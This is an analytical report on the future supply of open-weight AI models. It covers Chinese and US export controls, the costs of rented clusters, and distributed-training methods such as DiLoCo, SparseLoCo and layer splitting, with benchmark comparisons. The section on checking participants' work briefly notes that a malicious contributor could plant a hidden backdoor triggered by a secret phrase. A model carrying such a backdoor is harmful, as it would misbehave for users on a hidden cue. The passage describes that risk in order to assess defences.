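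*A Third Path* (Long, 2025) argues that companies could control the AI market even if models become cheap and interchangeable. Standard Oil gained a monopoly by controlling distribution, although the price of kerosene fell from 26 cents a gallon to 5 over thirty years. Large technology companies already own the products through which most people would use AI.

Closed models also leave users with no say in how a model behaves. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* warns that centralised development nearly guarantees models that follow one closed organisation's idea of alignment. Users can also lose access, as Anthropic's customers did in June when the company switched off Fable 5. As a remedy, Prime Intellect (2024) proposed in its founding statement that people contribute computing power, money and code to a shared model and own part of the result.

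Long describes the dependence accurately, but the prediction that releases will end is weaker. Users need "at least one" capable developer to keep releasing models, so they lose their supply only if every such developer stops, and some have a lasting reason to continue. Nvidia's chief executive said early in 2026 that open models generate one in every four tokens, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026). Many of the companies that run those models don't design their own chips and buy Nvidia's. Nvidia can therefore profit from a model it gives away, whereas Long assumes that the developer has to earn its money back from the model's users.

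Decentralized training projects also rely on models that others release openly. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous Research said it planned to train its Hermes 4 model on top of a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

Pluralis's own solution would not produce an open-weight model. Long thinks that volunteers will never supply enough computing power for a frontier run, so contributors must be able to earn money from the model, which they could not do if anyone could copy the weights. Pluralis therefore splits the model among the participants so that none of them ever holds all of it. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) develops this design further. Long argues that an open training process matters more than possession of the weights, but a business could not run such a model on a disconnected machine.

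### How releases could end without an American ban

China could cut off the largest supply of open models by itself. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July 2026 to discuss limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models. Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* reported that the talks extended to open models, although curbs would undermine Beijing's offer of free models as a development tool for poorer countries. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, attributes Beijing's interest in curbs to worry about the models' hacking abilities. Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) predicted that the "golden age" of frequent, highly capable open releases was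 ending.

The draft rules turned out milder. On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) to add 23 AI technologies to the list of those that China bans or restricts for export. The proposal leaves out technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, so it would not affect existing open models. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before transferring a listed technology abroad or licensing it for use there.

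A ministry spokesperson told the state news agency Xinhua that officials would issue automatic licences for new open releases almost as soon as a company applied (Xie and Huang, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). Companies could also keep selling access to restricted models through websites and apps without an export licence.

A social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV later gave the thresholds for large models: training compute above 10^26 operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability among the top ten in the world (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). Separately, companies could not export any large model trained on what China classes as "core data".

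Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, so a successor of the same size would be over the limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters and about 10^25 operations, is below both numerical limits, but a similar model could still be covered if it ranked in the top ten. Because the ranking changes as new models come out, this test would tend to cover the releases that users of open models want most.

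These rules have not stopped releases so far. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by 22 October, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. But the licensing system would let Beijing end open releases of the strongest models simply by having the ministry stop approving them automatically.

Chinese companies may also decide to stop releasing open models. A product director at Z.ai told the newsletter ChinaTalk in November 2025 that "it is necessary to be open right now for people to use our models". That reason weakens as the models become well known. The House Homeland Security Committee sees licences like Kimi K3's as a sign that Chinese developers have already begun to make money from their free releases. In the United States, Meta has introduced its first premium AI product, though it still publishes weights.

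American chip controls could slow Chinese releases of open models. Chinese laboratories have used Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a US licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that if Moonshot lost this access entirely, it would expect a year or more between major releases, twice the present interval. The rule restricts training but not publication, so it is more likely to delay Chinese open models than to end them.

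### How fast existing weights age

If every release stopped tomorrow, people would still have the models they had already downloaded. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is 93 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure, would be 458 days behind, or about fifteen months, by December 2027.

This overstates the loss for routine work. A model that sorts customer complaints well in 2026 will sort them just as well in 2027. One analyst told DW, the German broadcaster, that China's leading open-weight models can already handle most tasks in most applications. Security teams would be affected sooner, because attackers with newer models would find flaws that an old model misses. Programmers would have to supply the documentation for recent software themselves, because the model would not have been trained on it.

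Developers could also slow the ageing of the weights they have by training them further with reinforcement learning, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. Prime Intellect has moved in this direction. Its investor Intel Capital presents reinforcement learning as the way for ordinary companies to improve their own models, now that a handful of laboratories dominate training from scratch. It is uncertain how long an old base model would keep improving this way. A group with little money would probably get more from another round of reinforcement learning on Kimi than from training a small new model.

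### American developers

American companies would be the most obvious replacement for Chinese ones. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model in early December, was 84 days further behind the closed frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro. In June, Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters, under a licence maintained by the Linux Foundation. Artificial Analysis gave it 47.7 points on its intelligence index, against 53.9 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. These scores use a different scale from the December scores given earlier. Tom's Hardware also lists Meta, Arcee AI and Reflection (the start-up behind Beam) among the American developers that publish weights.

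Estimates of how much users depend on Chinese models vary with the measure used. Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the year to August. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts their share of usage among the top models on OpenRouter at roughly 61%. The OpenRouter figure is probably the better guide to what businesses would have to replace, because downloads include many small and old models.

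Users who replaced them with American models would lose some capability and might pay more, but they would still have open weights. The supply would depend on a few companies' plans, and none has promised to keep publishing its best work.

### Developers in other countries

There are fewer independent sources of open models than countries that have one. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model in June, Singapore has a national one, and the United Arab Emirates has K2-Think. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that all three build on Alibaba's Qwen. Without new Qwen releases, their developers could keep fine-tuning the versions they have, but would need a new base model from another source to keep up.

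Mistral, in Paris, is a stronger candidate. It publishes its flagship model, Large 3, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which sets no limit on the number of users. Voss, a technology commentator, objects that outsiders still cannot rebuild the model, because the licence does not cover the training data or the training process. Users therefore depend on Mistral, as they do on other developers, but neither Washington nor Beijing controls it, so it could keep releasing models if those two governments restricted their own developers.

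European law does not currently block this source of open models. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must assess the risks, carry out adversarial testing and report incidents. European regulators have had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. These duties could make a release slower and more expensive, but they do not require developers to get permission.

### Training on a rented cluster

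Instead of waiting for a company to release a new base model, people can raise money, rent chips in one data centre, train a model there and publish the weights. The BLOOM project did something close to this with a grant of computing time. It brought together 1,000 researchers from more than 70 countries, and its final training run took 117 days and cost about €3 million.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips with a combined peak of 15.8 × 10^18 operations per second, according to Gensyn's *GPT@home*. That is about 10^15 per chip. Meta achieved 38–43% of the peak in practice, so each chip did about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second.

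Suppose a group wants to train a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes about 5 × 10^23 operations, or eight times as many as INTELLECT-1:

5 × 10^23 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 1.25 × 10^9 chip-seconds ≈ 350,000 chip-hours

A cluster of 1,000 chips would finish in about two weeks. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, this would cost about $700,000. The table gives the same calculation for other cluster sizes, and also at $4, because rents vary with contract length and demand.

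| Training run | Operations | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $4 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10^22 | 42,000 | $83,000 | $170,000 |
| The 8-billion-parameter example | 5 × 10^23 | 350,000 | $700,000 | $1.4 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | 6.7 million | $13 million | $27 million |
| A run at the state-law threshold | 10^26 | 69 million | $140 million | $280 million |

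These costs cover only one successful run. Staff, data preparation, failed experiments and later reinforcement learning would add to them, perhaps multiplying the total several times for an inexperienced team. A small group might also use its chips less efficiently than Meta did, although newer chips should do more work per dollar than the H100.

Even so, many foundations and companies could afford the smaller runs. Pluralis raised $7.6 million in its seed round. At $2 per chip-hour, that would rent enough chips for 5.5 × 10^24 operations, more than half of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main training run. A run of 10^26 operations takes 200 times as much computing as the 8-billion-parameter example and would cost $140 million or more, so a government, a very large donor or a group of companies would have to fund it. Just Security is probably right that most governments and universities will never be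 able to build frontier models from scratch.

Long rejects this route because whoever awards the grant controls the direction of the research, may not have enough chips for larger runs, and pays for one model with no commitment to the next. Renting from a commercial provider removes the limit on chips but costs money. The lack of commitment is harder to fix, and a model that nobody replaces becomes outdated. The July open letter signed by Microsoft and other companies calls for wider access to computing for researchers and public investment in shared datasets. These measures would make repeated runs easier, but the letter does not commit anyone to pay for the runs.

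Paying people for the use of scattered machines would not avoid the problem either. Long concedes that if organisers have to raise the money first and pay by the amount of computation, decentralising has no clear benefit unless it is cheaper than a central cluster. Distributed training therefore has an advantage over renting only if contributors accept less than the market rate or take a share of the model as payment.

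### What would close each source

The sources differ in who can close them. Most of the American measures under discussion affect only one.

| Source | What would close it | What would leave it open |
|---|---|---|
| Weights already downloaded | A ban on use, for the people it binds | Rules on publication, export or new downloads |
| New Chinese models | Beijing refusing licences, or the companies turning to closed models; for Americans, Hawley's import ban or a broad Commerce rule on use | An Entity List entry; the remote-access rule, which may slow releases |
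| New American models | Export controls on weights with no exemption for published ones; a federal safety test that bare weights fail; the companies' own decisions | The state laws; measures aimed only at Chinese models |
| New models from other countries | Similar laws there, or the developers' own decisions | Measures aimed only at Chinese models; the current European duties |
| A new model from a rented cluster | A ban on publication that applies to models of that size; a power to block the training | Company decisions to stop publishing; rules with thresholds above the run |

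One American rule could, in theory, affect several of these sources. The 2025 control on closed weights also covered models produced abroad with chips subject to US export controls. If the Commerce Department revived that control and removed the exemption for open weights, it could claim authority over a Mistral model trained on Nvidia chips. France might not help enforce the claim, but a European developer might still comply to avoid losing access to future chips.

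The strongest open models would disappear only if three things happened together. The Chinese government would have to refuse licences for the country's leading models, or Chinese companies would have to close them. The US government would have to block publication of comparable American models, either by changing the export exclusion or by imposing a test that weights alone could not pass. Developers elsewhere would also have to stop releasing theirs, because of their own governments, American chip controls or a lack of money.

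Smaller models would remain available under that combination if the rules had thresholds, as every frontier-model law and proposal so far does. A foundation could still spend $700,000 renting a cluster and publish the resulting model. To end all new centrally trained open models, a ban would have to cover small ones too, in every country where someone could rent a few hundred chips. No government discussed here has proposed such a ban.

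If developers stop releasing open models for purely commercial reasons, as Long expects, people could still rent a cluster of any size they were willing to pay for. Distributed training would then compete with rented clusters on cost and model quality.

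## How a model is trained from scratch over the internet

Fast cables connect the chips in a rented cluster, while scattered machines have to communicate over the internet. According to Snewin in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, the cables are 100 to 1,000 times faster. Most work on distributed training therefore aims to send less data, but each method lowers model quality, slows training or requires participants to have better hardware.

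### The cost of exchanging every update

In ordinary data-parallel training, every machine holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of each batch of text. It calculates a gradient, a list with one number per weight showing how to adjust that weight. At every step, the machines average their gradients and all make the same adjustment, so their copies stay identical.

Take a model with 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek's earlier V3, and an upload speed of 60 megabits per second (Mbps), which is typical for a home. At 16 bits per number, one machine needs this long to send one gradient:

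671 × 10^9 × 16 ÷ (60 × 10^6) ≈ 179,000 seconds ≈ 50 hours

Epoch AI estimates that a whole training run done this way would take 5,000 years. It assumes about 235,000 steps, each requiring an exchange that takes eight days, counting both sending and receiving at 32 bits per number. More machines would not help, because each would still have to send a full gradient.

### Exchanging updates rarely

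The simplest saving is to let the machines work alone for longer. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe a method from Google DeepMind that does this. A "worker" here is one machine, or several in the same place, with its own copy of the model. Each round goes as follows:

1. Every worker starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Each worker trains its copy on its own share of the data for H steps, often several hundred. It uses AdamW, a standard optimiser (a rule for turning gradients into changes to the weights) that adapts the step size for each weight. This is the inner optimiser.
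3. Each worker subtracts its new weights from θ. The result is its pseudo-gradient, which sums up all H steps in one list of numbers.
4. The workers exchange their pseudo-gradients and average them to get Δ.
5. An outer optimiser, Nesterov momentum, combines Δ with m, a running total of earlier averages, and updates the shared weights:

   m ← βm + Δ

   θ ← θ − α(Δ + βm)

Here α sets the size of the update and β sets how much of the earlier updates carries into this one.
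6. Every worker takes the new θ and starts the next round.

With H = 500, the workers communicate 500 times less often, which would cut Epoch AI's 5,000 years to ten.

In its first tests, with eight workers and a 150-million-parameter model, DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, against 15.30 for ordinary data-parallel training with the same computation. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. A conventional run that used the same data and computation in smaller batches reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. Communicating every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised DiLoCo's perplexity by only 2.9%.

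Later tests were less favourable. Douillard and colleagues found that adding workers did little harm, but each new worker also brought more data and computation. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) kept the training budget fixed for a model of 512 million parameters and measured its loss, another score for prediction errors. Ordinary training reached 2.69. With an exchange every 15 steps, DiLoCo reached 2.76 with eight workers and 2.82 with 32. With an exchange every 100 steps, it reached 2.87 with eight workers and 3.05 with 32.

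Epoch AI estimates that going from one worker to eight lowers a model's quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extending that trend to 10,000 workers suggests that they would need six times the compute of a central cluster to make an equally good model. Nobody has tested DiLoCo with nearly that many workers, so the sixfold figure is a rough guess. Still, it suggests that the method works better for a few dozen well-equipped sites than for thousands of home computers.

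The quality loss occurs because the workers' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and their average is worse than a model trained in one place. The loss is hard to notice in a large run because few organisers can afford a second, centralised run for comparison.

### Sending less in each exchange

DiLoCo makes exchanges rarer, but each one for the 671-billion-parameter model would still take 50 hours. SparseLoCo, the method that Sarfi and colleagues propose, shrinks the message as well. After its H steps alone, each worker:

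- adds to its pseudo-gradient whatever it left unsent in earlier rounds, slightly reduced;
- divides the result into blocks of 4,096 numbers and keeps only the largest few in each;
- rounds each of those to one of four levels, which takes two bits;
- sends these values with their positions, and saves the rest for the next round.

The message is the compressed form of βe + Δ, where e is the unsent remainder. The new e is the part of βe + Δ that the message leaves out. This remainder replaces DiLoCo's outer momentum. Adding the same compression to DiLoCo while keeping its outer momentum works badly, perhaps because the momentum keeps pushing the few weights that had large updates.

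Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used SparseLoCo to train a model of 72 billion parameters over the internet, keeping 64 numbers in each block. Each number takes two bits for its value and 12 for its position, since 2^12 = 4,096. A block therefore takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 65,536, a saving of 73 times. (Their own figure of 146 times compares it with 32-bit numbers.) With the same settings, the 50-hour upload becomes:

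671 × 10^9 × (896 ÷ 4,096) ÷ (60 × 10^6) ≈ 2,450 seconds ≈ 41 minutes

The next table applies this to Epoch AI's run of 235,000 steps, counting only the time one worker spends uploading.

| Method | One upload | Number of uploads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, 16 bits | 50 hours | 235,000 | 1,300 years |
| Every 30 steps, 16 bits | 50 hours | 7,800 | 44 years |
| Every 30 steps, compressed | 41 minutes | 7,800 | 7 months |
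| Every 500 steps, compressed | 41 minutes | 470 | 13 days |

Downloads take longer than uploads because each worker needs every other worker's update. With 20 workers, each would download 19 files of about 18 gigabytes per round. At 500 Mbps, that takes about an hour and a half, so the seven months in the third row would become two years of communication. At 60 Mbps, the downloads alone would take 13 hours per round.

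By the same arithmetic, the figures reported for the 72-billion-parameter run seem inconsistent. Lidin and colleagues report that each exchange took 70 seconds on average, compared with 20 minutes of computation, on links limited to 110 Mbps up and 500 Mbps down. But their settings imply updates of about 2 gigabytes. At those speeds, uploading one update would take 143 seconds and downloading the other 19 about ten minutes, so the chips would have been computing for about 62% of the time, not the reported 94.5%. The reported exchange time would roughly fit links eight times faster, so perhaps the limits were really in megabytes per second.

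Under good conditions, compression can leave a model's quality almost unchanged. With eight workers exchanging updates every 15 steps, SparseLoCo reached a loss of 2.70, almost the same as ordinary training. It made 163 exchanges of 17 megabytes each, instead of 2,445 exchanges of 1.02 gigabytes each. That run kept about 3% of the numbers, whereas the 72-billion-parameter run kept half that share and had more workers. In tests with 16 workers, which were closer to the larger run's settings, the loss was 2.76 with an exchange every 15 steps and 2.92 with one every 50.

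Long gaps between exchanges also call for larger messages. With an exchange every 100 steps, keeping 1.6% of the numbers gave a loss of 3.02, and keeping 25% gave 2.82. The 13 days in the table's last row would therefore probably mean a noticeably worse model.

Too much compression raises the loss. Sarfi and colleagues found no difference between two bits and full precision, but at one bit the loss jumped from 2.70 to 4.79. Choosing at random which numbers to send, instead of sending the largest, also raised the loss, to 2.98. Problems in a live run can be harder to diagnose. Late in the 72-billion-parameter run, the loss began to level off, and the organisers had to reduce the size of the outer updates to get it falling again.

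Another improvement is to send part of the model while the chips keep training, instead of stopping to send all of it. Sarfi and colleagues tried this with a one-billion-parameter model split into three parts. This method cut the largest single transfer to a third and left the loss unchanged, though the total amount of data sent stayed the same.

### Splitting the model by layers

DiLoCo and SparseLoCo both need every worker to hold the whole model. AdamW stores four numbers per parameter: the weight, its gradient and two running averages. At four bytes per number, a model with 671 billion parameters needs 10.7 terabytes of memory. Each participant in the 72-billion-parameter run had to supply a machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips, which together have about 1.5 terabytes. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, says such a machine rents for about $50 an hour and objects that almost nobody can join on those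 terms.

Splitting the model lets smaller machines take part. Pluralis gives each machine a few consecutive layers, called a stage. A machine with the first stage processes a piece of text and passes its intermediate results, the activations, to a machine with the next stage. The last stage compares the prediction with the real text, and corrections travel back through the same stages. Several machines hold copies of each stage, so machines that hold the same stage also have to average their gradients.

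These large transfers happen at every step. For a model of 7.5 billion parameters, Snewin calculates that the activations for one sequence of 4,000 tokens take up 67 megabytes. Sending them takes about 5 seconds at 100 Mbps, or nearly three minutes across 32 stages, and training needs hundreds of thousands of such passes.

Pluralis compresses the activations about a hundredfold, which cuts each transfer to 0.05 seconds. It restricts every layer's output to the same limited set of directions, so a much shorter list of numbers can describe the output exactly. At first, this restriction made the model recover more slowly from sudden jumps in the loss. The engineers' fix made the compression inexact until they froze some of the model's scaling parameters, which caused little or no loss of quality in their tests.

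Larger models suit this method better. Epoch AI notes that as a model's layers get wider, the data passing between them grows in proportion to the width, but the computation inside them grows with the square of the width. Machines therefore spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data.

Macrocosmos, the company behind Orion-100B, tested the idea with 16 stages, each on a single Nvidia A100 chip that rents for about $1.25 an hour. Compression shrank the activations from 140.6 to 2.2 megabytes, and the system trained at about 65% of data-centre speed. At that speed, scattered chips save money only if they rent for less than 65% of the price of clustered ones. The test machines had a median upload speed of 856 Mbps, about 14 times the home speed used above. The company stopped the run after 1.1 billion tokens, which is enough to measure speed but not the quality of a finished model.

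Splitting by layers also makes the machines more dependent on one another. A DiLoCo worker can carry on alone if another disappears. In a layer-split run, training stops if every machine holding a stage leaves, and resumes when a new machine loads that stage from a saved copy. Saving the model is also awkward, because the stages advance at slightly different rates. Pluralis saves them all at the same clock time instead of at the same training step.

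### Splitting the model by experts

Machines can also divide the training of a mixture-of-experts model by expert, because each expert is a separate block of weights. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes SPES, a method that assigns each machine its own experts. Each machine trains only those experts and the layers that all machines share. After 50 or 100 steps, the machines average the shared layers and copy each expert from the machine that trained it.

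When training a model of two billion parameters on 16 machines, SPES used 35 gigabytes of memory per machine, compared with DiLoCo's 55, and a third less total traffic. Every machine still stores the whole model, and saves memory only by not storing the gradients and running averages for other machines' experts. It therefore always needs at least a quarter of the memory DiLoCo uses for weights, gradients and running averages. For the 671-billion-parameter model, that minimum is 2.7 terabytes, far too much for a home computer.

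Each expert also learns from less text, because only the machines assigned to it update it. To compensate, Zhang and colleagues blend similar experts early in training, which raised the average score on eight tests from 49.0 to 51.0. A centrally trained model of the same size scored 50.0. Spreading the work over more machines lowered the average slightly, from 50.6 with two to 49.5 with eight.

The experiments don't show that SPES works on home connections. The test machines communicated at 13 to 17 gigabits per second, more than 200 times the 60 Mbps in the earlier example. In the 7-billion-parameter test, each machine uploaded 9.8 gigabytes per round, which would take about 22 minutes at 60 Mbps.

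### Machines that join, fail or fall behind

Volunteers' machines drop out constantly, and the more machines take part, the more likely it is that at least one will fail during an exchange. If 300 machines each have a 1% chance of failing, all of them will succeed in only about one exchange in 20. *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021) reports that in experiments with several hundred volunteers, most steps had at least one participant with network trouble.

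Their remedy was to have machines average in small groups and change groups between rounds. With 64 machines in groups of four, three rounds give every machine the exact average, since 4^3 = 64. A machine that fails disrupts only its own group. Because machines differ in speed, each one processes as many examples as it can until all the machines together reach a target batch size. This keeps training mathematically equivalent to an ordinary run with large batches.

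Pluralis accepts incomplete averages instead of repeating them. During its public run, some machines averaged with only a tenth of their peers. Those machines then continued with slightly different weights, a problem called weight drift. The system averages a small part of the weights every five steps to bring the copies back together, and it removes any machine that fails two averages in a row.

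To catch up, a machine joining the Pluralis run first downloads 2.4 gigabytes for each layer, which takes about four minutes at 80 Mbps. If it falls more than five rounds behind, it has to start again. The software originally gave new machines work immediately to measure their speed, but slow machines that kept joining and leaving held up the whole run. New machines now go to the back of the queue.

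The 72-billion-parameter run had more participants than it needed in a typical round, so replacements were ready when someone left. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates each round and the system used 16.9 of them, with a maximum of 20. About 30% of submitted updates went unused, either because they failed checks or because they were surplus. Low participation still disrupted the training schedule, and the organisers had to hold the learning rate steady for 13,500 steps to make up the missing tokens.

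### Checking and paying for work

If anyone can join, some participants will send useless updates to collect a reward, and a few may try to damage the model. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe Gauntlet, the checking system that the 72-billion-parameter run later used. A validator, a computer that grades the participants, applies one participant's update to its own copy of the model and measures the loss on a small sample of text:

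score = loss before the update − loss after it

A useful update gets a positive score. Scores vary a lot from round to round, and the validator can test only some participants each time, so it keeps a running ranking like those for chess players.

The updates are public, so a participant could copy someone else's. To catch this, Gauntlet gives each participant its own text to train on. An update trained on that text should improve the model more on it than on a random sample, but a copied one will not. Everyone else gets checks that take less computing power. Participants have to submit on time, in the right format, and with a few sample weights to show that their copy of the model is up to date. In the 2025 version, each failed check cut part of the participant's rating by a quarter.

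Participants earn tokens on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for AI work. The 2025 version subtracted the lowest score from each score and squared the results before dividing the reward. Someone with a score of 2 after the subtraction therefore earned twice as much as two people with scores of 1 combined. Squaring encourages people to combine their chips into one strong entry, but also favours those who can afford many chips.

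A single extreme update could still do damage before the ranking reflected it, so Gauntlet rescales updates to keep any one from dominating the average. Lidin and colleagues accept that some malicious behaviour may escape detection. For example, the loss test would reward an update that improved predictions on ordinary text but also planted a hidden backdoor, training the model to misbehave when its input contains a secret phrase.

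Checks are less developed for models split by layers, where each machine returns intermediate results rather than an update to the whole model. Pluralis verified only that participants were running the right code, which Snewin calls weak verification. Macrocosmos opened a 15-billion-parameter run to the public in June 2025, and overload and attacks brought it down almost immediately. The later Orion-100B test did not accept untrusted machines, and Cruz lists open participation as future work.

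### What remains central

Even in the most open of these runs, a small group makes most of the important decisions. For the 72-billion-parameter model, the organisers chose the training text, converted it into tokens and put it online for participants to download. They also wrote the software, set the training schedule and changed it during the run. After pretraining, they fine-tuned the chat version without the open network.

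Daily operation also relies on centralised services. Participants exchanged their updates through storage from one company, Cloudflare. Several validators can grade work on Bittensor, but in the 2025 version the one with the most money at stake supplied the official copy of the model and the list of accepted participants. Lidin and colleagues say later versions could decentralise these roles. Pluralis has an "authorizer" that decides which machines may join. If one of these services failed now, the run would probably stop until someone replaced it.

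Who can publish the model depends on how the run divides it. When every worker has a full copy, as with DiLoCo, SparseLoCo and SPES, any participant could upload the weights without the organisers' agreement. If each machine holds only a few layers, someone has to collect all the layers before the model can be published. The organisers can do that, or they can design the system so that nobody can, as Pluralis intends. Distributed training therefore produces an open-weight model only if the organisers release it or give each participant a complete copy.

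## Measuring distributed runs against the models they would replace

The largest finished model from distributed training is Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI and its partners released in March 2026. At least 70 participants contributed to it over the internet. Its training compute was:

6 × (72 × 10^9) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 operations

That is about a twentieth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main run and less than 1/200 of the 10^26 threshold in the state laws. The model does about as well on standard tests as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in 2023.

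### Finished models and speed tests

Some distributed runs trained models with more parameters than Covenant-72B, but only for a short time, to show that the machines could keep up with one another. None of these runs produced a usable model. The number of parameters is therefore a poor measure of a run unless the number of training tokens is also given.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Machines | Links | Who could join | Finished? |
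|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14, with 112 H100 chips | Internet | Approved participants | Yes |
| DiLoCoX-107B (2025) | 107 billion | Not stated (4,000 steps) | Not stated | 20, with 160 A800 chips | 1 Gbps, simulated | The researchers | No |
| SPES-2B (2026) | 2.1 billion, 0.8 billion active | 500 billion | 2.4 × 10^21 | 16, with one L40S chip each | 17 Gbps | The researchers | Yes |
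| SPES-7B (2026) | 7.3 billion, 1.6 billion active | 500 billion | 4.8 × 10^21 | 4, with 32 A800 chips | 13 Gbps | The researchers | Yes |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | About 17 at a time, with at least eight B200 chips each | Internet, 110 Mbps up | Anyone with such a machine | Yes |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 48, with one A100 chip each | Internet, 856 Mbps up | The company | No |
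| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330, mostly with consumer chips | Internet | Anyone | Yes |

The Orion-100B run is the clearest case of a speed test. Macrocosmos rented 48 chips in five US data centres and ran them for about two days. The model was trained on one token for every 90 parameters, compared with 15 tokens per parameter for Covenant-72B and 100 for INTELLECT-1. Cruz calls the run a demonstration that the system is viable. It averaged about 65% of data-centre speed, and reached 82% over six hours when no machine dropped out. At its 9,000 tokens per second, processing Covenant-72B's training text would still have taken almost four years. More machines would shorten that, but nobody has yet shown how well a 100-billion-parameter model trained this way performs.

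DiLoCoX-107B provides some discouraging evidence on quality. In *DiLoCoX*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) combined splitting a model by layers with infrequent, compressed exchanges. All the chips were on one network, which the researchers slowed to 1 Gbps with software. After 4,000 steps the loss was 4.20, compared with 3.90 for ordinary training with an exchange at every step. Qi and colleagues call the difference negligible, but the losses correspond to perplexities of about 67 and 49. They report no benchmark scores.

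DiLoCoX also reports a 357-fold speed-up over ordinary training on the same slow link, from 10.4 to 3,728 tokens per second. At the higher speed, a trillion tokens would still take eight and a half years. The method's two main savings also reduce quality somewhat. Without the adaptive compression, the loss fell to 4.02, but the speed dropped to 1,168 tokens per second.

Pluralis-8B is smaller, but it comes closest to the popular picture of distributed training, with strangers lending their home computers. Its contributors joined and left throughout a 40-day run, according to *Agora* (2026). Together they processed about 170,000 tokens per second, which is:

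6 × (8.6 × 10^9) × 170,000 ≈ 8.8 × 10^15 operations per second

Each H100 chip in Meta's cluster did about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The 330 contributors therefore did the work of roughly 22 data-centre chips, which anyone could have rented for all 40 days for about $42,000, at the $2 per chip per hour assumed earlier. Pluralis-8B shows that consumer machines can train a model of this size, but that it takes many of them.

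### Scores beside centrally trained models

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two earlier distributed models and three centrally trained ones on the same seven multiple-choice tests, which cover school science, common sense and general knowledge. The hardest for a weak model is MMLU, which has questions on dozens of academic subjects. Guessing on MMLU scores 25%.

| Model | Where it was trained | Operations | Average of the seven tests | MMLU |
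|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 6 × 10^22 | 57.7 | 32.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | Data centre | 8.4 × 10^22 | 61.3 | 41.7 |
| Consilience 40B | Internet | 2.9 × 10^23 | 49.0 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10^23 | 69.6 | 67.1 |
| K2 65B | Data centre | 5.5 × 10^23 | 69.3 | 65.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | Data centre | 8.4 × 10^23 | 71.3 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B used about as much compute as K2 65B, a model from the research group LLM360, and scored almost the same. Covenant-72B did better on science and MMLU, and K2 did better on common sense. This is good evidence that a distributed run like Covenant-72B's can produce a respectable model at this scale.

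The comparison with Llama 2 is weaker evidence that distributed training does not reduce model quality. The models were trained on different text, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled. Covenant-72B was trained on DCLM, a collection of filtered web pages that did not exist when Meta trained Llama 2. Better data could hide a loss in quality from infrequent exchanges. Pluralis avoided this problem by also training a reference model centrally, and its distributed model performed within a small margin of it.

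The first run of Consilience 40B, from Nous Research's Psyche network, shows that more compute does not guarantee a better model. It used almost five times as many operations as INTELLECT-1, but the resulting model scored lower on all seven tests and did no better than guessing on MMLU. Lidin and colleagues describe the project as ongoing, so later versions may be better.

The smaller SPES models also performed about as well as centrally trained models of similar compute. SPES-7B scored 43.8 on the harder of two school science tests, compared with 43.2 for MoE++, a centrally trained model that used about 1.5 times as many operations in training. The machines trained at 97% of the speed of a conventional cluster, though their links were far faster than a home connection.

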